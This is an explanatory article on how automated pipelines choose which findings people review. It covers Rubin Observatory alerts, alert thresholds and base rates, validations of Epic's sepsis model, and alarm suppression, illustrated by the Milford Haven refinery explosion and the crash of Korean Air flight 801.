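# Deciding which machine findings people should see: human oversight of AI systems that analyse large sensor and data streams

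## How a sensor pipeline turns measurements into findings for people

Many instruments and monitoring systems record more data than people can look at, so software examines the data first and passes a small part of it to a person. How much that person can oversee depends on how well the software selects. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, for example, photographs the southern sky with the largest digital camera ever built. On the night of 24 February 2026, it sent out its first public alerts, 800,000 data records that each mark one change in the sky. The next day, the observatory announced that it expected the number to rise to as many as seven million a night.

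*The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher design figure of up to 10 million alerts from 10 terabytes of raw images. The early counts came from a small part of the sky. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) reports that, as late as 8 May 2026, alerts covered only the fields that Rubin revisits most often and one field around the galaxy M49. The ten-year survey had begun by the end of June, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026).

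Nobody could check these alerts one by one. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026), which covers images from a smaller commissioning camera, reports that 35 volunteers from the project labelled a little over 11,000 detections as real or false over roughly three months. The first public night produced about 70 times as many alerts. Full-time staff would work faster, but even at five seconds per alert, seven million alerts would take about 9,700 hours, a full shift for some 1,200 people every night. A finding here means anything the automated analysis marks as possibly worth attention, and escalation means passing a finding to a person for a judgement. The review budget is the number of findings that people can examine properly in a given time.

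Other fields have the same structure. In a hospital, bedside monitors measure heart rhythm and blood oxygen continuously, and a nurse responds when a reading crosses an alarm limit. Security teams use software to scan login records and network traffic, and analysts examine the small share of events it flags. In nuclear-test monitoring, software turns seismic and acoustic signals from around the world into lists of possible events, which analysts review.

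### From an image to a detection

A pipeline of this kind runs through eight stages: measurement, detection, scoring, suppression and grouping, ranking, human review, action, and feedback into the system.

Rubin takes a new image about every 40 seconds. Software removes the instrument's marks from each image, then calibrates brightness and position. Alerts have to go out within about two minutes, and *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026) describes some of the steps in the alert pipeline as prioritising speed over strict quality, with only a minimal set of measurements. The pipeline therefore makes some compromises before any selection starts.

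The software detects changes by image differencing, which means subtracting a template from the new image. The template is built from earlier images of the same patch of sky through the same filter. Anything unchanged cancels out, leaving a new supernova as a bright dot and a faded star as a dark one. According to *Alertissimo* (Vujčić, Srećković and Babarogić, 2025), a brightness difference, positive or negative, counts as a detection if it is more than five times the noise. This is called the "five-sigma rule" because sigma is the usual symbol for the typical size of random noise. If the noise followed a bell curve exactly, a deviation that large would turn up about once in 1.7 million independent measurements. One Rubin image has 3.2 billion pixels, so chance alone still produces some detections.

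The rule also misses some faint events. For *Data Preview 1*, the team added artificial point sources to the images and counted how many the software recovered. The software found more than 95% of sources with a signal-to-noise ratio above 6. It found half of those at about 5.07, because noise pushes a source near the detection threshold below it about as often as above it.

Most false detections come from the subtraction itself. The two images have to match in position, sharpness and brightness, and a slight mismatch leaves a residue that looks like a change. Astronomers call such detections "bogus". Before any filtering, the 35 volunteers found about nine artefacts for every real source, and bright stars were the main cause. The backgrounds of bright galaxies are also difficult. *DETECT* (2026) re-examined 15 targets, chosen to test a tool for sources embedded in bright galaxies, and estimated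 that about 36% of the five-sigma detections among them may be spurious. Most of the false ones had a signal-to-noise ratio between 5 and 10, and none was above 10. Raising the cut to 10 would have removed them all from this small sample, but it would also have removed every real event with a lower ratio.

Poor templates make detections less reliable. *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* (2026) describes an urgent search in which Rubin staff had to use templates from a different camera. Flaws in those templates contaminated many of the detections, and an on-call team inspected difference images by eye at positions where other groups had already reported candidates.

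### Scoring, and how to count the errors

The next stage scores each detection. For *Data Preview 1*, the team trained a neural network on small cutouts of the template, the new image and the difference image. The network outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1 that the detection is a real object in the sky. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a detection.

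On its test set, this model had an accuracy of 98.06%, a precision of 97.87% and a recall of 98.27% (astronomers call precision "purity" and recall "completeness"). These figures imply that about half of the test detections were real, compared with only about one in ten in the unfiltered images. The table below applies the model's error rates to 10,000 detections with the same mix as the unfiltered images.

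| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 983 | 17 | 1,000 |
| Artefact | 193 | 8,807 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,176 | 8,824 | 10,000 |

The 193 flagged artefacts are false alarms, and the 17 real sources that the model did not flag are misses. The base rate is the share of all examined events that matter, here 1,000 in 10,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged events that matter, here 983 of 1,176, or 84%. Recall is the share of events that matter that the system flags, here 983 of 1,000, or 98%. Precision is 14 points lower than in the test of the same model, only because artefacts are more common.

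What counts as important depends on who is asking. For someone hunting asteroids, a perfectly real supernova is a false alarm.

An average can also hide a group that the model handles badly. Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy*, report that classifiers of this type have exceeded 99% accuracy and that one could call the task a "solved problem", though they still see room for improvement. The Rubin model's recall on its own test set seems to bear them out. Then the team checked it against known asteroids and human labels, with the threshold at 0.5:

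| Type of object | Cases checked | Share the model kept |
|---|---|---|
| Solar System objects | 5,988 | 93.5% |
| Transients, such as supernovae | 99 | 73.7% |
| Variable stars | 316 | 3.5% |

The model dropped nearly every variable star because, for technical reasons, the team could not add artificial ones to the training data. The test set lacked them too. The figures come from the commissioning camera and an early model, and the team planned to train later models on a broader range of examples, so the figures do not describe today's alerts. They do show that a recall of 98% on a test set applies only to the kinds of event included in that set.

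### Filters, brokers and the people at the end

Suppression is any rule that hides, merges or delays findings before anyone sees them. Some suppression is routine, such as when Rubin's software groups repeated detections at the same position into one object and tags those that match a known asteroid. Users then add their own rules. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) searches for unknown asteroids in live Rubin alerts. It discards unidentified detections that belong to an object with more than two detections, on the reasoning that an asteroid would have moved. This rule removes about a quarter of all unidentified detections, but it would have removed only four of 6,793 unidentified detections close to catalogued asteroids. That is a very good trade-off, at least for asteroids that move like the catalogued ones.

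Most of the filtering happens outside the observatory. Vujčić and colleagues explain that bandwidth and other practical limits keep Rubin from sending its full stream to everyone, so the stream goes to brokers, which are software systems that process the alerts and serve them to scientists. Rubin Observatory lists seven brokers that receive the full stream (ALeRCE, AMPEL, ANTARES, Babamul, Fink, Lasair and Pitt-Google) and two more, SNAPS and POI Broker, that take a subset from one of the seven. Brokers compare alerts with existing catalogues, classify them, often by machine learning, and let users write filters, which are sets of conditions that an alert either passes or fails. The observatory gives the example of a filter that passes an alert if the object is brighter than 21st magnitude, is less than six days old and has two earlier detections.

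Classification at this stage is far from complete. Fink has handled more than 230 million alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, an earlier and smaller survey. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) reports only that more than half of them have a classification. A filter that selects a particular class will miss the unclassified alerts.

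*GOATS* (Soraisam, Avner and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole path from alerts to follow-up observations on two nights in February 2026, shortly before the public launch. Rubin produced about one million alerts on the first night and two million on the second. The team ran two filters on ANTARES, whose requirements included a reliability score above 0.9, a point-like shape and, in the broader filter, activity within the past 30 days. Alerts that passed appeared in a Slack channel, where team members checked them in real time and picked targets by criteria such as brightness and whether the available telescopes could see them. They followed 18 alerts from 16 objects, roughly one alert in 170,000, and obtained spectra for seven targets.

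People ranked candidates informally here. *RevolIACT* (2026), a proposal for a network of gamma-ray telescopes, would instead have a software agent rank alerts by scientific interest and chance of detection, then assign telescopes "without waiting for a human decision". Automating these decisions is attractive because it saves time. In the GOATS demonstration, the first request to the Gemini telescopes went out 21 minutes after the alert. Soraisam and colleagues calculate that it could have gone out within 8 minutes if they had not been checking other candidates in the meantime.

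The action at the end of the pipeline is usually another observation, but there isn't enough telescope time to follow up every alert. *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (Kocevski, Margutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a field moving from a shortage of discoveries to a shortage of follow-up. Rehemtulla and colleagues expect that the vast majority of the transients Rubin detects will never get a spectrum, the measurement that best identifies an object. This shortage weakens the last stage, feedback, in which reviewers' labels and follow-up results become training data for the next model. If only escalated findings are labelled, the next model can't learn from the ones the previous model rejected.

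### Three forms of oversight

In the first form, often called "human in the loop", a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The GOATS team chose its targets this way. The approver sees every action the software proposes, but not the cases where it proposes nothing.

In the second form, "human on the loop", the software acts while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a duty astronomer can cancel an observation that the software has ordered. The person will probably miss a wrong action that looks ordinary. They will probably also miss a failure to act, because nothing appears on the screen for them to cancel.

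A person can also set the rules beforehand and check the results afterwards. Every broker filter works like this, and so can the automated follow-up of supernovae, in which software finds, reports and classifies an explosion with no human action. Nobody sees individual cases as they are processed. The later check covers only the cases someone selects, which could easily be just the ones the system acted on.

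Real pipelines mix these forms, so claims about oversight are easy to misread. In the GOATS demonstration, people approved every follow-up observation, but this approval covered only 18 alerts. Filters written in advance had already removed nearly all of the other three million.

The central difficulty in supervising such a system is that the people in charge see mostly what its own rules selected. They can work out precision from those findings, but for recall they also need everything the pipeline examined and did not escalate. A reviewer who finds nine good candidates in every ten cannot tell from those ten whether the system dropped one event or a thousand. The Rubin team discovered how its model treated variable stars because it had drawn detections for labelling at random, whatever their score. Had the volunteers looked only at detections the model kept, they would have seen a cleaner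 list with very few variable stars and had no obvious reason to ask where the others were.

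## Setting the alert threshold when important events are rare

The Rubin team set the threshold at 0.5 when it checked its model against known objects. A lower threshold would have kept more real objects but also let in more artefacts. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the mid-twentieth century, describes this trade-off for any system that scores events.

On a graph, the scores of unimportant events form one hill, and the scores of important events form another further to the right. The hills overlap because some unimportant events look alarming and some important ones look ordinary. The threshold is a vertical line, and the system flags every event to the right of it. Recall is the share of important events that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unimportant events that it flags.

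Suppose the scores of important and unimportant events form two bell curves of the same width, with their centres three standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the centres catches 93% of the important events and flags 7% of the unimportant ones. Raising it to the centre of the important events' curve cuts the share of unimportant events flagged to 0.13%, but the system then misses half of the important ones.

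Plotting recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. To get a better curve, the designers need better measurements or a better model, so that the scores of important and unimportant events overlap less. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen important event scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two bell curves above give 0.98.

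People can easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. In the Rubin example, the false-alarm rate was 2%, but 16% of alerts were false. The ROC curve doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss, and P the probability that an event with a given score is important. Leaving the event unflagged has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FA. Flagging is the cheaper choice when P × C_miss is at least (1 − P) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

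P ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) credits the proof to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, and the threshold rises to 0.8. In monitoring, a miss is usually far more harmful than a false alarm, so the threshold is far below 0.5.

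The same rule has a second form, which makes the base rate visible. The likelihood ratio, L, is the number of times more common a score is among important events than among unimportant ones. Bayes' theorem links it to the base rate, p:

P / (1 − P) = L × p / (1 − p)

Substituting this into the cost rule gives the condition for flagging:

L ≥ ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FA / C_miss)

Suppose the base rate p is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Then (1 − p) / p is 9,999, and dividing by 1,000 gives a likelihood ratio threshold of about 10. Expressed as the probability that an event is important, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An event that is 99.9% likely to be unimportant is therefore worth checking, because a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

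### When people can review only 500 findings

Now suppose a system examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are important, and its reviewers can examine 500 findings a day. The base rate is again 1 in 10,000. The table compares two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.04% |
| Important events flagged | 95 | 60 |
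| False alarms | 9,999 | 400 |
| Total flagged | 10,094 | 460 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 13% |
| Important events missed | 5 | 40 |

A 1% false-alarm rate on nearly a million items produces about 10,000 false alarms. The looser threshold therefore sends the team 20 times as many findings as it can examine. If the reviewers picked 500 of them at random, they would find about five important events. With the stricter threshold, they can examine every finding and would see 60 important events.

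The cost rule still favours the looser threshold. Counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 1,000, the daily total is 14,999 for the looser threshold and 40,400 for the stricter one. Each of the 35 extra events comes with about 274 extra false alarms, well below the break-even point of 1,000. The rule goes wrong here because it assumes that someone will examine every flagged finding. Once the reviewers are fully occupied, each false alarm they examine can also leave a real event unexamined.

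When the review budget is fixed, it makes more sense to rank events by likelihood ratio and flag as many from the top as people can review. No other rule has higher recall at the same false-alarm rate, by a standard theorem in statistics. This ranking rule ignores waiting times, which matter when findings arrive in bursts. The cost rule is still useful for deciding whether the budget is large enough. In the example, more reviewers would be worth paying for, since about 275 extra reviews would catch another event worth 1,000.

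The other remedy is to improve the model. To keep 95% recall within 500 reviews, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04%, a 25-fold reduction.

### When the rule's assumptions fail

The rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and this is often little more than a guess. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 1,000 times, the required likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 100 and the probability threshold from 0.1% to 1%. How much worse a miss is also varies from case to case. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the obvious solution of giving each record its own threshold, but then someone has to estimate how bad each kind of error would be for each record.

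The scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that a stated probability matches how often the event turns out to be important. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that ranking events correctly is not enough for a cost-based threshold. If a model assigns 0.1% where the true figure is 0.01%, events at a 0.1% threshold produce about 10,000 false alarms for each important one, ten times what the costs justify. If the probabilities are too low, the system drops events that people should have seen, and nobody is alerted to the mistake. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also warns that a fixed cost threshold can't guarantee error rates when calibration is poor.

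Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. Among 10,000 events with a true probability of 0.1%, one would expect ten to be important, but chance could easily produce six or fourteen. An alternative, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* also describes, is to try every threshold on a set of labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. This works without calibrated scores but needs labels for events the system would not have flagged.

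Finally, the base rate has to stay stable. With the stricter threshold in the running example, if important events fell from 100 a day to 10, the system would flag about 406 findings, and only 1.5% of them would be important. If important events rose to 1,000 a day, the system would flag about 1,000 findings. Precision would be high, at 60%, but the team would have time to review only half the findings. An outbreak or a large cyberattack could cause such a rise, so the review budget may be too small when the findings matter most.

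### The first Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have tested these ideas on a large scale with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan's health system published an external validation of the model, a test by people other than its developer on patients the developer had not used. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, a recall of 33%. Flagging 18% of patients at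 random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model's recall was less than twice as good as chance. Precision was 12%.

Many of the correct alerts also came too late to add much. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the study found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation and other reports involving the company. The dispute was partly about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

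A later Michigan study found that the model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss when the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection, so the score seems to have reflected the doctors' suspicions more than it anticipated them.

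### What changed with the second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adapt to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently for comparison. For each site, the researchers chose the threshold that gave 60% recall.

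| Health system | Sepsis rate | Score threshold | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

At the same recall, the old model's precision ranged from 7% to 14%, so the new one is a clear improvement, though most of its alerts are still false. The table also shows that precision depends on the base rate. MetroHealth had a third of Oregon's false-alarm rate but lower precision, because sepsis was much less common there. The threshold that gave 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get a very different result.

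The 60% recall leaves out some cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower recall there to about 42%. The definition of sepsis also required a body fluid culture and antibiotics, so the misses do not include patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated.

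In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing the scores to clinicians. Of 198,494 encounters, 2.9% counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, but only 1.2% under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting. The AUC was higher for the quality-reporting definition (0.94 versus 0.89), but precision was higher for Sepsis-3 at every threshold, partly because more patients met that definition.

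For Sepsis-3, the threshold that best balanced recall against false alarms was a score of 9. It gave a recall of 82% and a precision of 11%, and flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 a day across the nine hospitals. There were roughly eight false alarms for every real case, so alerts at this threshold are worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the harm of eight false alarms. Dutta and colleagues made the same comparison over a range of thresholds and found a net benefit only where false alarms were given little weight.

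The scores were also poorly calibrated. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and precision never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached. To use the cost rule, a hospital therefore has to measure how often patients with each score develop sepsis, rather than enter 10 as the threshold for a 10% risk.

The two studies had mixed results on whether the new version still relies on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores up to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). Accuracy fell only slightly, and the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy for Sepsis-3 when they stopped at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. The new model clearly does better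 than chance, but some of its accuracy may still come from doctors' existing suspicions.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

In most of these figures, a hospital stay counts as one event, but the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and each score can trigger an alert. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 31,951 hospitalisations both by stay and by individual score. They used the new version, without local adaptation, at a threshold of 25.

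Precision per stay was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers checked at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The per-stay results were better partly because repeated false alarms for the same patient counted only once. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alarm, because they typically stayed for 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

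Other evaluations don't show such a large drop in the AUC. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 when they used their locally trained copy to predict Sepsis-3 within eight hours. Local training and the way Tuttle and colleagues averaged the results over the hours of a stay may each explain part of the difference. But precision was low in all three studies. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

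The count per alert is usually more useful for setting a threshold, because each alert takes staff time. The count per stay is better for decisions that staff make once per patient, such as putting someone on a watchlist. A hospital that plans its staffing from the per-stay figure could badly underestimate the work.

### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

Even a correct alert may not change a patient's treatment. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts of any type, with 3,409 patients who had sepsis. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients received them about five minutes sooner on average with alerts, which could also be due to chance. The review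 concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening.

Its search ended in June 2024, before the SCREEN trial's results appeared. The trial covered about 60,000 adults and, as NEJM Journal Watch describes, introduced electronic alerts on 45 hospital wards at different, randomly assigned times. The nurse and physician received an alert when a patient met at least two of the three criteria in qSOFA, a simple bedside score. Staff had received training and were expected to acknowledge each alert and document their response. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was significantly lower with the alerts, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024).

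The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) still recommend screening acutely ill patients at high risk, but they recommend several other scores over qSOFA as a single screening tool. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* attributes this to qSOFA's lower recall. The alert with the encouraging trial result therefore used a score that the guidelines now advise against using alone. Training and a required response may have mattered as much as the score, but the trial can't separate their effects because the wards received all three together.

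There is much less evidence that Epic's model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on the model was introduced. They warn that the result may be biased, partly because the hospital may have started to detect milder cases. Neither they nor Wong and colleagues measured whether the new version reduces deaths.

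In the cost rule, a miss should be weighted by the harm an alert would have prevented, which can be much smaller than the harm of sepsis. If most alerts concern patients whom doctors are already treating, or bring treatment forward by only a few minutes, a miss should count for less and the threshold should be higher. A hospital can't work out this weight from recall and precision alone, because it also depends on what staff do differently after an alert.

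## Rules that merge, mute or discard findings

A hospital with too many sepsis alerts can raise the threshold, or keep it and hide some of the alerts, for example by showing only the first one for each patient in a shift. Most monitoring systems have such suppression rules, and the scoring model's recall doesn't account for the important events they remove. If six rules act one after another and each removes 1% of the important events that reach it, together they remove about 6%, even if the model misses nothing.

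### Six common rules

The simplest rule merges duplicates. If a new finding shares a key with an earlier one, such as a sensor, an account or a position in the sky, and arrives within a set time window, the software adds it to the existing entry. This can save a lot of work. The International Society of Automation mentions plants with more than 100,000 "chattering" alarms a day, meaning alarms that switch on and off repeatedly, often within a minute. But the rule can also hide a second event that shares a key with the first. If security software merges all alerts about one account, a thief's login may be hidden in the entry for the owner's forgotten password. It helps if the software shows how many findings it has merged and sends a new alert when the pattern changes.

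Grouping by common cause merges findings from different sources. When a network switch fails, every computer behind it becomes unreachable. Software with a map of the network can report the switch failure and hide the other alerts, so a technician sees one alert instead of several hundred. But if one of those computers has also failed for a reason of its own, nobody will find out until the switch works again. In nuclear-test monitoring, grouping the thousands of aftershocks that can follow a large earthquake saves analysts a lot of time, but a country could try to hide a test among them.

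Deadbands and time delays reduce repeated alarms from a reading that hovers around a limit. If an alarm sounds when a tank is more than 80% full, and ripples move the reading from 79% to 81% and back every ten seconds, the alarm would sound 8,640 times a day. *Suppressing Plant Alarms*, from the control-system supplier Emerson, lists the usual remedies. A deadband keeps the alarm on until the reading has fallen some way below the limit, say to 78%. An off-delay keeps it on for a set time after the reading returns to normal. An on-delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed above the limit for a set time.

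The deadband reduces the 8,640 alarms to one. But if the tank then fills to 95%, that alarm will still be on, so the operator gets no new warning unless a second alarm is set at a higher level. An on-delay of 15 seconds makes every real alarm 15 seconds late. It also hides anything shorter, such as a ten-second drop in a patient's blood oxygen, however often it happens.

Muting means switching off alerts from a source that has produced many false ones. A guard who mutes a door sensor that reacts to the wind no longer has to check the door each time, but also won't be alerted if a burglar comes through it. The risk grows with the size of the muted area and how long it stays muted. People also tend to forget about alerts they no longer get.

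Software with a plausibility limit treats any value beyond the limit as an error. Some limits come from physics. A temperature below absolute zero, for example, must be a fault. Other limits come from experience, such as the lowest value anyone has reliably measured. A limit based on experience catches more faults, but it also treats real record-breaking events as errors, and those may be the events people most need to see.

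A less drastic rule keeps an odd value but adds a quality flag to mark it as doubtful, perhaps because the detector was saturated. This saves reviewers from spending time on faulty readings. But many users work only with unflagged data, so for them a flag has the same effect as a deletion. It can hide any event that looks like an instrument fault, including a real flash bright enough to saturate the detector.

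### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have some of the most detailed rules for managing alarms. The main documents are ISA-18.2, an American standard that ISA first issued in 2009, and EEMUA 191, a British guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. According to Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*, ISA took the British guide into account, and the international standard IEC 62682 builds on ISA-18.2. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response", so an event that requires nothing of the operator belongs in a log.

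The table shows typical benchmarks from an article by Emerson. Many companies copy such figures directly from the standards.

| Measure for each operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
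| Time in flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds works like a deadband, so a rate that hovers around ten isn't counted as repeated floods. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering warns that operators can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. It also reports that several thousand alarms a day are common in the industry, far above the target of 288.

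ISA-18.2 is meant to reduce the number of alarms before anyone has to mute them. A team reviews each proposed alarm and records what the operator should do, how much time they have and what will happen if nobody responds. Anyone who later wants to mute the alarm can use this record to judge what might go wrong.

The safeguards depend on who mutes an alarm and for how long. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time and keeps it on a list of shelved alarms. Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service while they repair a sensor, but they need authorisation and sometimes another way to monitor the equipment. A permanent change needs a formal review, with a written reason and approval.

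Engineers can also program the system to mute alarms automatically. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes software that detects whether a machine is starting up, running or shut down, and adjusts its alarms to match. After an emergency shutdown, the software can temporarily hide the alarms that such a shutdown normally causes, which gives the operator a much clearer view. But if a pump breaks during the shutdown and sets off one of the expected alarms, the operator won't see that alarm.

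### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several connected units. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were hurt, none seriously.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes how staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The control system showed one valve as open when it was closed. Liquid built up behind the valve, and the plant's relief system eventually sent so much of it into a drum in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, that the drum overfilled. A pipe leading from the drum then broke.

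In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they shared the alarms equally, each had to deal with about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. HSE concluded that the number of alarms made their response less effective. It also found that the control-room displays gave no proper overview of the process.

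Many of these alarms were probably true, meaning that a reading had crossed its limit, so removing false alarms would not have solved the problem. The operators needed fewer alarms about the consequences and more help finding the cause. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have shown that liquid was building up, even though the valve reading was wrong. Automatic flood suppression might also have helped, but only if it left the drum's level alarm visible. Its designers would have had to foresee that a fire in one unit could lead to an overfull drum in another.

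Daily averages are of little use for detecting such a flood. One operator could receive all 275 alarms in eleven minutes, then 12 more during the rest of the day, and still meet the daily target of fewer than 288.

### Korean Air flight 801

The US Federal Aviation Administration dealt with too many alarms in Guam by switching nearly all of them off. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 was approaching Guam's airport at night when it hit high ground about three miles away, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

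The National Transportation Safety Board's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) gives the probable cause of the accident as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to monitor him. It lists the FAA's muting of a warning system as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training.

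The muted system was the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system, which runs on the ground. It compares an aircraft's current and predicted altitude with a safe minimum and alerts an air traffic controller, who can warn the crew. It is separate from the ground proximity warning system in the cockpit, which did work on flight 801.

The FAA installed the ground system at Guam in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers complained of numerous false alerts, so in March 1993 technicians prepared new settings that muted all alerts within 54 nautical miles. This left alerts active only in a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes the change as temporary until someone found a better solution. Staff at the Guam facility, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre had reportedly agreed to it, but nobody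 documented the agreement.

The new settings took effect in February 1995. That July, FAA evaluators noticed that the system was muted but recorded this only as information, so nobody had to follow it up. A software update in April 1996 kept the same settings, and a second evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention the muting. By the time of the crash, the temporary fix had been in use for two and a half years. If the muting had had a time limit, like the one on shelved alarms in process plants, the alerts would have come back automatically, and someone would have had to justify muting them again.

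After the crash, investigators ran a simulation with the system's original settings. It produced an alert 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The radar controller would have had to pass the warning to the airport tower, and the tower would then have had to radio the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time to relay the warning and for the crew to avoid the accident.

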